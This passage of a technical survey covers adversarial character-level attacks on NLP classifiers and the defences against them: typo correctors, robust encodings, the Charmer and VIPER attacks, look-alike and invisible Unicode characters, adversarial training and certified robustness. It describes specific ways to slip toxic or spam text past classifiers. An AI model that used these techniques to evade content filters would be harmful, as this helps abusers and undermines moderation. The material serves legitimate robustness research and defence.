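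FiRo also has no exact robust accuracy, because each output depends on three typed words and the reachable outputs can't be listed one word at a time. Nguyen and Chen report only accuracy under attack, which is a disadvantage for anyone who needs a guarantee. FiRo looks like the better choice when users mostly make accidental typos, since it works with a classifier trained on ordinary text and loses little accuracy when there are no typos. It also did better than RobEn at finding the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a task in which RobEn's table often erases the names. On 53,154 real typos from public code repositories, FiRo corrected more accurately than the semi-character network, though the test didn't include RobEn.

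### The same idea for other kinds of edit

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) applied a similar method to attacks that replace words with synonyms. It groups words whose vectors are close together and gives each group the code of its most frequent member. Two settings control the groups, the largest distance between synonyms and the number of synonyms per word, and they have the same role as $\gamma$. If they are too small, an attacker can find a synonym with a different code, and if they are too large, the groups include words with different meanings.

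Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, studied classifiers that guess who wrote a piece of source code. An author can disguise their style by rewriting a "for" loop as a "while" loop or changing the way the program prints, without changing what the code does. Their defence converts every program to a standard form before classifying it. It raised accuracy on disguised programs by as much as 70% over undefended models and added under 12 hours of training time, compared with more than 20 days for training on attacked examples.

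They also worked out what such a defence must give up. Consider an attacker who may apply any number of allowed changes, and link two inputs when one change turns the first into the second. A classifier is robust on a connected component of this graph only if it gives every input in it the same label. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore

$$\sum_{C}\;\max_{l}\;\sum_{x\in C}P(x)\,P(l\mid x),$$

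where $C$ runs over the components and $l$ over the labels. If 60% of the probability in a component belongs to positive texts and 40% to negative ones, the best robust classifier answers "positive" for all of them and gets the 40% wrong. Allowing another change can never raise this maximum, and lowers it whenever it joins two components with different most likely labels.

The result applies directly to reordered letters, because further swaps only produce orderings the attacker could already reach. A single typo can't turn "at" into "about", but a classifier that must be robust on every word still has to give both the same label when the rest of the sentence is unchanged. Each word in the sequence "at", "aet", "abet", "abut", "about" is one typo from the next, so all five must share a label. Agglomerative clustering avoids this by giving up full protection for "abet".

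Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed *RETVec* at Google. It uses a small network, trained to resist typos and other character-level attacks, to turn each word into a vector of 256 numbers. They report that classifiers using these vectors are significantly more resilient to typos than those using other common inputs. But if a word and its typos get similar vectors instead of identical ones, the attacker still has many distinct inputs to try, and there is no short list of encodings to check.

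Work on exact shared codes seems to have slowed. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, places RobEn outside its main groups of methods, alongside methods that process text as images. The experiments on these encodings use BERT-sized classifiers, and Sperduti and Moreo leave the use of sorted text with generative language models to future work. A table like RobEn's could be placed before a large model without retraining it, but if the table replaced "host" with "heart", a model that had not learned the codes would treat the word as "heart".

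## Edits outside the set a defence assumed

The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues and the encoding of Jones and colleagues were designed for typos that follow the restricted rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both with Charmer, first with all the rules in force and then with one rule lifted at a time.

### Lifting one rule at a time

They placed the corrector before a published BERT model and fine-tuned a second BERT on the agglomerative encoding. On unaltered SST-2 reviews, the corrector system was 88.5% accurate and the encoding system 83.9%. The attacker could make up to ten edits. The last two columns give accuracy after the attack, calculated from the success rates.

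| Rule lifted | Success against corrector (%) | Success against encoding (%) | Accuracy left, corrector (%) | Accuracy left, encoding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 0.96 | 26.3 | 83.1 |
| Lowercase English letters only | 99.2 | 98.1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| First letter fixed | 98.6 | 88.9 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| Last letter fixed | 93.9 | 71.7 | 5.4 | 23.7 |
| No words under four letters | 74.6 | 0.96 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
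| No second edit to a word | 74.1 | 5.5 | 22.9 | 79.4 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With every rule in force, the attack defeated the encoding on about seven reviews. Lifting any one of the first three rules let it defeat the encoding on most of the reviews.

The corrector did badly even when the attack followed the rules. It had done much better in the tests by Pruthi and colleagues, but their attacker was allowed at most two edits and could substitute only neighbouring keys, while Charmer was allowed ten edits and could substitute any letter. In one published example that follows the rules, changing "astounding" to "antounding" made the corrector output "annoying".

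### Why some rules matter and others don't

If the attacker can use characters the defence did not assume, a single digit or punctuation mark usually turns a word into [MASK], because the encoding's table has few strings that contain one. The attacker can then erase the words that matter most. In one example, "æharming" became [MASK]. Converting "æ" to "ae" first would not have helped, because "aeharming" isn't an allowed typo of "charming".

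Removing this rule probably also lets the attacker type a space, which is not a lowercase letter. Both defences assume that spaces separate words correctly.

Changing a word's first letter takes it out of its cluster, because all the words in a cluster begin with the same letter. Deleting the "c" of "charming" gives "harming", which the table looks up as a different word. The attacker can therefore choose a replacement as well as erase the original. The corrector has a similar weakness, because it stores the first letter in its own part of the input vector. The typos in its training never changed that letter, so the corrector could rely on it throughout training.

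The same reasoning applies to the last letter, but the attack succeeded less often there, particularly against the encoding. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a new ending often produces another form of the same word, as when "charm" becomes "charms", so the sentiment stays the same.

Short words made no difference to the encoding because Jones and colleagues had not excluded them. The small rise for the corrector is unsurprising, since most short words reveal little about whether a reviewer liked a film.

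The 5.5% for repeated edits may reflect the search more than the encoding. Two typos in one word can produce a string that is not an allowed typo of any word, such as "chxarmqing", and the encoding turns that into [MASK]. An attacker with ten edits could erase five words this way. But the first typo usually leaves the code unchanged, so the classifier's scores don't change, and a greedy search ranks that edit no higher than any other harmless one. A search that tried edits in pairs might do much better.

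### False robustness or a narrow guarantee

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness and that training on attacked text is more promising. The experiment supports this criticism more strongly for the corrector than for the encoding.

Jones and colleagues claimed robustness only to a stated set of typos. Their exact results on SST-2 imply that allowed combinations of typos could fool their system on at most about 2.9% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Charmer's 0.96% under the rules is consistent with that limit. The other rows of the table concern texts that the guarantee does not cover.

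Most people who deploy a classifier want to know how it will perform when someone tries to evade it, and an attacker has no reason to leave first letters alone. The 80.7% robust accuracy that Jones and colleagues report is correct for the per-word typo set, but that set leaves first letters unchanged, so the figure is misleading as a forecast of accuracy under attack.

The corrector never had a guarantee. With it in place, the unrestricted attack also needed slightly fewer edits, averaging 1.28 per success compared with 1.47 for BERT alone. A misled corrector can output a complete but wrong English word, which may harm the classifier more than a few odd subword tokens.

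Adding the missing edits to the encoding would reduce its accuracy or its protection. Under the current rules, words with different first or last letters can never share a typo, which divides the vocabulary into at most 676 groups, one for each pair of letters. If typos could change those letters, "good" would share typos with "food", "wood" and "goods", and each of those words has neighbours of its own. Clustering by connected components would probably merge most short words into one cluster, and agglomerative clustering would have to give up much more accuracy or much more protection.

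### Giving up one word

The restricted rules are meant to keep every word readable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that they are too strict for sentence classification, where an attacker can destroy the meaning of one word as long as the sentence keeps its meaning.

Anyone can see that the review "it 's a ch rming and often affecting journey" is positive, and most people will recover "charming". The corrector turned the broken word into "cold running". A spammer would accept one damaged word in a message that the recipient still understands.

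The argument fails when the label depends on the damaged word. In a task where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, Charmer changed "are not able to be searched" to "are Got able to be searched", and the classifier changed its answer. A reader might well change their answer too, because the edit removed the negation. A greedy search targets the words that influence the classifier most, and these are often the words that determine the correct label.

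A fair test would show people only the altered text and ask them for the label. Pruthi and colleagues did this for 50 reviews attacked under the restricted rules. For unrestricted attacks there is only an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.90 for attacks on the corrector, compared with 0.85 for restricted ones. The unrestricted attacks needed fewer edits, which probably explains their higher score. Some of the successes in the table are probably unfair, and the paper doesn't count them. But even if readers rejected a third of the successes with other characters allowed, the attack would still have fairly beaten the encoding on about 65% of reviews, so the main finding would hold.

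### Split and joined words

Both defences return one word for each string they receive, so they handle added or deleted spaces badly. If an attacker splits a word, each half is processed separately. The encoding turned "asto nding" into "also nothing", and "aff ecting" into "adolf eating". Deleting the space in "truly charming" gives "trulycharming", which is neither in the vocabulary nor among its typos, so the table would replace both words with a single [MASK].

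*On The Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (2022) describes more extreme attacks by Gröndahl and colleagues, which add a space after every character or remove all the spaces. The most effective one removed the spaces and then added the word "love". Removing every space from a 20-word review takes 19 edits, more than Charmer's budget of ten, but a patient reader can still understand the result.

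Systems that infer word boundaries should be more robust to edits to spaces. When Jezabek and Singh let their attack edit spaces as well as letters, MockingBERT lost almost no further accuracy on SST-2, while plain BERT lost another 3.4 points.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Many characters resemble an English letter. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, built an attack called VIPER that replaces each character with probability $p$ by one of up to 20 similar ones. They defined similarity in three ways:

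- by image, comparing 24 × 24 pixel pictures of the characters
- by name, so that "Latin small letter a with grave" counts as similar to "Latin small letter a"
- by hand, with one accented version of each letter

Six people then tried to recover the original sentences. Even when VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, they restored at least 93% of them on average in every condition. With the accented letters, they recovered 75% of sentences perfectly, no worse than the 72.5% for unchanged sentences, where they also made copying mistakes. The neural systems lost up to 82% of their performance, although VIPER does not search for harmful replacements.

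A neural network has no built-in information about what letters look like. Eger and colleagues trained a language model on a billion words and found that the characters with the most similar learned vectors almost never looked alike. Vectors computed from pictures of the characters, training on altered text, and rules that restore the original letters all helped substantially as defences, but none brought performance back to its level on clean text.

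Some replacements are invisible to readers, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", which usually looks the same but has a different code. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automatic fact-checking, describes a method by Boucher and colleagues that uses such letters together with invisible characters and control codes. These characters are missing from the classifier's vocabulary, so the tokenizer outputs an unknown token or the wrong pieces. The attacker needs only the classifier's scores and searches for edits by differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and improves a pool of candidates.

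*What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) lists the characters involved. One is invisible and normally keeps two neighbouring letters from joining. Another is the backspace code, which can remove a character from the displayed text. A third switches the display to right-to-left, so a string stored as "doog" appears as "good".

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that invisible and look-alike characters survive delivery by text message and that text containing them looks the same as ordinary text on Android and iOS, so deployed filters do encounter them.

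### Misspellings collected from users

Most of the edits described so far come from researchers' ideas about what an attacker might do. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead collected more than 600,000 misspellings from 18 million sentences that people had written online. Their method, ANTHRO, groups words by sound using an extension of Soundex, an old code for surnames. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" get the same code. ANTHRO also treats "0" as "o" and "@" as "a", and can keep more than one opening letter. A string counts as a variant of a word if it shares the word's code and is within a chosen Levenshtein distance of it.

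People misspell words in ways that the typo rules don't anticipate. They repeat letters ("diiirty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), change the spelling but keep the sound ("republikan"), or capitalize part of a word to make a point ("democRATs"). Not all of them are trying to fool a classifier, so *CRYPTEXT* (2023) separates altered text in general from adversarial examples, which must also change a model's answer.

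Le and colleagues tested how realistic the earlier attacks are by generating altered versions of offensive words and checking how many appear in real comments. Of TextBugger's versions, 51.6% appeared on Reddit but only 7.1% in a collection of 34 million news comments. For ANTHRO the figures were 82.4% and 55.7%. Almost none of VIPER's versions appeared in either place. ANTHRO has an advantage because it can only suggest strings that someone has already typed, but this doesn't affect the low figures for the other attacks.

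They then attacked classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, and measured how often an attack made an abusive text pass as harmless. The table shows averages over the three tasks for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that keeps capital letters and accents.

| Attack | No normalisation (%) | Accents removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 100 | 10 |
| DeepWordBug | 44 | 48 |
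| TextBugger | 79 | 79 |
| ANTHRO | 85 | 85 |

Removing accents stops almost all VIPER attacks but does nothing against attacks that use ordinary letters. VIPER succeeded on only 7% of texts against the lowercase version of BERT, whose tokenizer already strips accents. Converting look-alike characters to plain letters as well cut DeepWordBug's success rate on that model from 58% to 4%; DeepWordBug used such characters in this test. TextBugger's success rate fell only from 83% to 81%.

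### What a budget counts and what normalisation removes

The Levenshtein distance treats all these edits alike, although they differ greatly in what a reader notices.

| Edit | Example | Distance | Visible change | Simple repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New first letter | "harming" for "charming" | 1 | a different word | none |
| Split word | "ch rming" | 1 | a gap | none |
| Joined words | "trulycharming" | 1 | a missing space | none |
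| Respelling by sound | "republikan" | 1 | a misspelling | none |
| Repeated letters | "diiirty" | 2 | a drawn-out word | shorten long runs to two letters |
| Hyphens | "de-pres-sion" | 2 | hyphens | delete them |
| Accent | "chârming" | 1 | an accent | strip accents |
| Look-alike letter | Cyrillic "а" in "charming" | 1 per letter | none | convert with a table |
| Invisible character | one inside "charming" | 1 per character | none | delete it |
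| Reversed direction | "doog" between two control codes | 4 | none | restore the displayed order |

A budget makes sense for the first four rows, where each edit makes the text harder to read and ten noticeably damage it. It also works for a few repeated letters or hyphens, but the distance grows with every extra "i" while "diiiiiirty" stays as readable as "diiirty". For look-alike and invisible characters, the number of edits means very little. An attacker could replace dozens of letters in a sentence with look-alikes, far beyond any budget in these experiments, without changing its appearance.

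It therefore makes sense to normalise the text first and count edits in what remains. The repairs also work well with the encoding, because once "diiirty" has become "diirty", it has a single typo inside the word, which the table covers.

Normalisation can damage text in other languages. Accents distinguish words in French and Spanish, Arabic and Hebrew need right-to-left codes, and some scripts use the invisible character that keeps letters apart. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters meant to look identical and another of characters that people commonly confuse, but converting every Cyrillic letter to a Latin lookalike would ruin a Russian message. A filter for several languages would have to apply such rules word by word, for instance only to words that mix two alphabets.

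## Training on perturbed text

Correctors, encodings and normalisation change the text before it reaches the classifier, and they fail on edits that their designers left out. Training on perturbed text changes the network instead. It can cover any edit that a program can generate, including changed first letters and split words, and it adds no running time once training is done. But, as Jones and colleagues point out, every task needs its own computationally intensive training run, whereas one corrector or encoding can serve many classifiers.

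### Average loss and worst-case loss

*Data augmentation* adds randomly edited copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training data. If $q(x)$ is the random procedure that edits a text $x$ and sometimes leaves it alone, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q(x)}\,L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

*Adversarial training* replaces the inner average with the largest loss over the uncertainty set, as in the objective of Mądry and colleagues. Computing that maximum exactly is infeasible for large sets of typos, so training alternates between running an attack that searches for a harmful edit while the network stays fixed and updating the network to lower its loss on the edited text.

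The two objectives can give very different values for the same network. In the earlier example, 60 of a review's 6,000 one-edit versions are harmful. Suppose the network has a loss of 3 on those 60, giving the correct label a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 0.1 on the rest, giving it about 90%. The average loss is only 0.13, but the worst-case loss is 3. Augmentation would rarely train on a harmful version. Adversarial training would always do so with a perfect search, but a weak search would make it more like augmentation.

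### The TRADES objective

The experiments with the best results use a variant of the worst-case objective called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) developed it for images in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts. The *natural error* is the share of unaltered examples that the classifier gets wrong. The *boundary error* is the share that it gets right until an allowed alteration changes its answer. For example, BERT's robust error on film reviews under one exhaustively chosen edit is 54.2%, the sum of a natural error of 9.7% and a boundary error of 44.5%.

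TRADES has one term for each part. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, with $p_\theta(x)$ for the network's label probabilities on $x$, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The accuracy term, $L(\theta,x,y)$, is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text. The consistency term is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities on the original text and on any altered version. The divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

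If the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on a positive review and 0.6 on its worst misspelling, the accuracy term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. If it gives "positive" only 0.2 on every version, the divergence is zero because the network is consistently wrong, and the whole loss comes from the accuracy term, which is 1.61. The divergence doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can be computed on unlabelled text.

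The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$) sets the balance between natural and robust error. They illustrate this with points on a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, where the attacker can move a point into the next stripe. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while one that always predicts "positive" has 50% of each. A very small $\beta$ leads to the first classifier and a very large $\beta$ to the second. The same conflict arises in text when a one-character edit changes the correct label, as from "not good" to "now good".

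On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered standard accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $\beta=6$, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.0% for the plain worst-case objective, but its standard accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

### Early results on BERT

Pruthi and colleagues tried both data augmentation and adversarial training before proposing their corrector. For augmentation, they added one randomly edited copy of each training review and fine-tuned BERT further. For adversarial training, they added altered reviews that fooled the current classifier, fine-tuned it, and repeated this with new ones until accuracy under attack on held-out reviews stopped improving. They picked at random from the altered reviews that fooled the classifier rather than searching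 for the most damaging edit. The table gives accuracy after the attacker's chosen edits.

| Edits at test time | Ordinary BERT | Augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| One swap | 64.1 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
| One deletion | 59.2 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| One keyboard slip | 54.3 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
| One insertion | 46.2 | 43.6 | 50.0 |
| One edit of any kind | 45.8 | 41.0 | 47.0 |
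| Two edits of any kind | 24.6 | 15.8 | 20.2 |

Augmentation helped a little against swaps, deletions and keyboard slips but made insertions more harmful, probably because one random copy per review covers a much smaller share of the possible insertions than of the possible swaps. Since the attacker can choose the kind of edit, augmentation lowered overall accuracy. Adversarial training gained only 1.2 points against one edit and did worse than no defence against two edits, a larger budget than the one used in training.

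Pruthi and colleagues observed that training error was low but the classifiers failed on attacks against words that were new at test time. If "beuatiful" appears in training, the network can learn that its tokens suggest a positive review, but this may not help with a misspelling of a word that never appeared in the training reviews. They also argue that sentiment labels are an indirect signal. A corrector gets a target for every word, whereas a classifier gets one label for the whole review and has to learn from it that a misspelling and its original mean the same thing. The corrector with the neutral word reached 75.0% accuracy against one edit, 28 points more than adversarial training.

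Jones and colleagues tested augmentation on the harder set, in which every word may carry a typo. They added four randomly misspelled copies of each training example and ran the same limited beam search as before:

| Task | BERT, clean | Augmentation, clean | BERT, attacked | Augmentation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 84.3 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 88.7 | 17.4 | 27.6 |
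| MNLI | 84.6 | 83.0 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 87.4 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 63.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average | 86.2 | 83.1 | 6.6 | 12.2 |

The gain is largest on MNLI, which has a very large training set. MRPC and RTE, where accuracy under attack fell, have the smallest training sets of the six. This fits the explanation about unseen words, although four copies are a tiny sample of the possible typos for any task. The accuracies under attack are again upper bounds.

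Jones and colleagues did not test adversarial training. They considered the gradient methods used for images impossible to apply to BERT because typos change the number of tokens. They also expected little from training with attacks that only query the classifier, citing the small gains Pruthi and colleagues had obtained.

Augmentation with random typos works better when the test typos are also random. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2018 study by Heigold and colleagues that found that training on noisy text can reduce the damage from noise.

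### A stronger search during training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried adversarial training again in 2024 with the full Charmer attack as the inner step. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for one pass through the training data, using the TRADES objective and a budget of one edit, and repeated this from five random starting points. For comparison, they trained other copies against TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces whole tokens. They attacked all the classifiers with Charmer, limited to one character edit, and with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The last two columns are calculated from the average attack success rates.

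| Training | Standard accuracy | Charmer success (%) | TextFooler success (%) | Accuracy left, Charmer | Accuracy left, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 33 | 4 |
| Against Charmer | 87.2 | 20.3 | 95.2 | 69 | 4 |
| Against TextGrad | 80.9 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 26 | 23 |

Training against Charmer more than doubled accuracy under a one-edit attack and lowered standard accuracy by 5.2 points. The attack success rate fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, and it varied by only about 1.2 points across the five runs, so chance can't explain the drop. By these figures, the classifier trained against Charmer gets more texts right overall than the one trained without it once attackers write about 13% of the texts.

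It is not clear why this worked when the 2019 attempt failed, because no experiment separates the possible causes. Charmer looks for the most harmful edit, while Pruthi and colleagues used any edit that fooled the classifier. TRADES also rewards consistency directly, which may make up for the indirect signal from sentiment labels. The GLUE version of SST-2 is also much larger than the earlier training data, so it contains more words.

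The result has a narrow scope:

- Charmer had only one edit at test time instead of its usual ten.
- The character attack at test time was the same one used in training. A one-edit ball is small enough to search exhaustively, so this gap would be easy to close.
- The budget counts Levenshtein edits, so the test leaves out swaps such as "beuatiful".
- The classifier was BERT-base, and the only task was sentiment.

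Abad Rocamora and colleagues prefer adversarial training to typo correctors partly because of this result. Charmer makes no assumption about first letters or alphabets, so the comparison with correctors is fair in that respect. But nobody attacked the adversarially trained classifier with the larger edit budgets that broke the corrector and the encoding.

### Character edits and word substitutions

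Training against character-level attacks did not protect BERT against token-level attacks, or vice versa. TextFooler, a token-level attack, succeeded on 95.2% of reviews whether or not BERT had trained against Charmer, a character-level attack. After training against TextGrad, another token-level attack, TextFooler's success rate fell to 71.4% but Charmer's rose by 3.3 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training against token-level attacks harms character robustness, but Charmer's success rate varied by 4.9 points across the five runs, so the rise could be due to chance. Accuracy under Charmer fell from about 33% to 26%, mostly because standard accuracy fell by 11.5 points.

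Charmer could change one character, while TextFooler's successful attacks on ordinary BERT changed about 17 characters on average. Those texts are far outside the set that the Charmer-trained network had to handle, so it is unsurprising that robustness to one typo did not extend to several new words. Robustness to ten typos might extend further, but the experiment did not test this.

Word substitutions may also reduce standard accuracy more than character edits do because they change the meaning more often. Hou and colleagues, who developed TextGrad, reported that 56.5% of their own attacks changed the sentence's meaning. If a substitution turns a positive review into a negative one, adversarial training penalises the network for classifying it as negative. This could explain why the network trained against TextGrad lost more than twice as much standard accuracy as the one trained against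 Charmer. During TextGrad training, standard accuracy and accuracy under character attack rose for about 400 steps and then started to fall, while under Charmer training both kept rising.

A developer who expects both kinds of attack could include both in the inner step, but these experiments don't show what that would cost.

### Cheaper searches

The full Charmer search is expensive to repeat at every training step, since one edit to an average SST-2 sentence takes about 770 classifications. (Zhang and colleagues put adversarial training for images at typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.) Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, reduced this with a method called LEAF. It works as follows:

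1. Pick $\rho$ random positions in the text, write a space at each one in turn, and keep the position where the loss is highest.
2. Try $\rho$ random characters at that position and keep the one with the highest loss.

With $\rho=50$ this takes 100 evaluations regardless of the text's length, which makes it easy to process many texts at once. With $\rho=1$ the method has only one option, so it makes a random edit. Increasing $\rho$ therefore gradually shifts training from augmentation to adversarial training.

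The researchers applied LEAF to the text half of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. Their objective resembles the consistency term of TRADES. If $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original text encoder and $f_\theta$ the one in training, they minimise

$$\sum_i\;\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}\big\lVert f_{\theta_0}(x_i)-f_\theta(x')\big\rVert^2,$$

so the new encoder has to give every altered caption nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. The training needs no labels, and other systems that use CLIP can take the new encoder without retraining.

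They then used the encoder to classify AG-News articles by topic, a task it had not been trained on, and attacked it with one edit from Charmer. Training with random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, and training with searched edits ($\rho=50$) by 18.7. Random edits therefore gave just over half the gain of searched edits, a much better result than they had on BERT in 2019.

A smaller CLIP model gave a direct comparison of the training attacks, averaged over three runs:

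| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after one edit | Seconds to attack 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 positions | 76.7 | 60.2 | 118.2 |
| Charmer, 1 position | 76.4 | 60.2 | 15.2 |
| LEAF, $\rho=50$ | 76.6 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| LEAF, $\rho=20$ | 76.9 | 58.3 | 1.8 |

Training with LEAF instead of the full Charmer search lowered accuracy under attack by less than half a point and was more than 30 times faster. A crude search was enough for training here, although the test still used the full search. An encoder trained on single edits was also more accurate than the other encoders in the comparison at every budget from one to five edits.

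When the training attack could make any edit, the encoder became more robust on text, but CLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5% because some edits changed the meaning. "A photo of a cat" is one edit away from "a photo of a car", and an encoder that gives both captions the same vector can't tell which photograph matches which caption. The researchers therefore excluded edits that produce a new English word, which kept most of the image accuracy and still improved robustness on text. Such a rule would also remove "now good" from a sentiment classifier's training set, but it would leave the classifier untrained on any attack that swaps one real word for another.

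### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on inputs with random character edits in about 10% of the words, at noise levels of 20%, 30% and 40%. For all three models at every level, accuracy on Yelp review sentiment stayed within half a point of accuracy after clean fine-tuning. Wrong labels did far more damage, reducing Qwen2's accuracy from 94.4% to 57.7% at the 40% level.

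These figures suggest that adding random typos to the training text reduces accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the 0.1-point loss on BERT in 2019. They don't measure protection against typos chosen to cause errors, because the study tests whether noisy training data harms a model and does not search for such typos.

Other kinds of training do not seem to make models robust to typos. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions at fixed typo rates. Instruction tuning raised the scores, but typos often lowered them at least as much as they did for the base models. With a typo rate of 40%, the scores of Gemma's instruction-tuned models on a set of multilingual maths problems fell from about 48 to 33.

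*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into 1 to 16 tokens of questions that each model had answered correctly. Larger models kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones, but still lost some.

Among these studies, only the one on CLIP uses character edits found by search in both training and testing. The same method could be used to fine-tune a generative model as a classifier, with roughly 100 extra evaluations per training text. So far, the evidence that adversarial training works against typos comes from BERT and CLIP's text encoders, mostly with a single edit.

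## Certificates that cover every edit within a budget

Adversarial training reduces the number of harmful edits that a search finds, but a better search may still find more. A *certificate* is a proof that no alteration of a particular text within a stated budget changes the classifier's label. The text's *certified radius* is the largest budget for which the proof works. Certified accuracy at $k$ edits is the fraction of texts that are correctly labelled and have a certified radius of at least $k$.

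Jones and colleagues check every reachable encoding, which also shows whether a typo can change the prediction, but only for typos that follow the restricted rules. The methods below aim to cover every edit within the budget, including changed first letters, punctuation and split words.

### Ranges for every number in the network

*Interval bound propagation* replaces each number inside a network with a range that is sure to contain it under every allowed edit. Suppose the attacker may replace one letter, and the allowed replacements keep the first number of the letter's vector between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.3. If the next layer computes twice the first number minus the second, the result lies between 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1.

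In general, a layer computes $Wx+b$ from its input $x$. If every entry of $x$ lies between the matching entries of $l$ and $u$, the output lies between

$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b\quad\text{and}\quad W^{+}u+W^{-}l+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. The ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on the two ends of a range separately. Repeating these rules layer by layer gives a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed replacement can change the answer.

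The ranges are safe but often too wide. In the example, they include the pair (0.5, −0.1), although there may be no letter with those two numbers. The problem is severe for text because, if the attacker can put any character at any position, the range at every position must cover the vectors of the whole alphabet. The ranges then include every text of the same length, so a proof would require the classifier to give all of them the same label.

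Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 for typos that replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) describes their method. The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides a small window along the characters, computes a vector at each position, and pools these vectors into one. The method runs every text with a single substitution through the network as far as the pooling step and records the smallest and largest value of each pooled number. It uses intervals only after this step. To cover more substitutions, it widens the one-edit ranges.

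Insertions and deletions cause two problems for this method. First, intervals need a fixed number of positions, and an insertion adds one. Starting the intervals after pooling solves this, because the pooled vector always has the same length. Second, stretching the ranges to cover several edits no longer works. Substitutions leave all the other characters where they were, so their effects on the character vectors add up, whereas an insertion moves everything after it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to insertions and deletions but could use it only for a single edit.

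The number of texts to run through the network also grows. With keyboard substitutions, the largest one-edit set had 206 texts on SST-2 and 722 on AG-News. With all insertions, deletions and substitutions, it increases to 33,742 and 85,686, because any character in the dataset can replace any other or be inserted anywhere. Training a network to do well on these bounds would mean repeating this computation for every training text, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues considered impractical.

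At one edit, the adapted interval method is of little use. It runs nearly the whole classifier on every altered text, so checking the labels directly takes about as long and gives the exact answer. On AG-News, the direct check took 29.1 seconds on average and found a robust accuracy of 62.1%, while the interval method took 31.5 seconds and could prove only 29.1%. Intervals were useful in the original setting because the one-edit texts also gave a guarantee for larger budgets.

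### A limit on how much one edit can change a score

Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose LipsLev, a certificate that needs less computation. It is based on a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the input is a text, the unit is one character edit, and the output is the *margin*, the score of the correct label minus the score of another label. If the margin is 4.0 and each edit can change it by at most 1.5, two edits leave it at 1.0 or more, so the label cannot change.

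Their network gives each character a vector, applies one or more convolutional layers, adds up the vectors at all positions, and multiplies the sum by a weight vector for each label. Between layers, the data are sequences of vectors rather than strings, so they measure change with the *ERP distance*, which works like the Levenshtein distance but weights each edit by its size. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. An insertion therefore doesn't count as a change to every later position.

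The limit then follows in three steps:

1. One character edit changes the sequence of character vectors by at most $M(E)$. This is the largest distance between two character vectors or the greatest length of a single one, whichever is larger.
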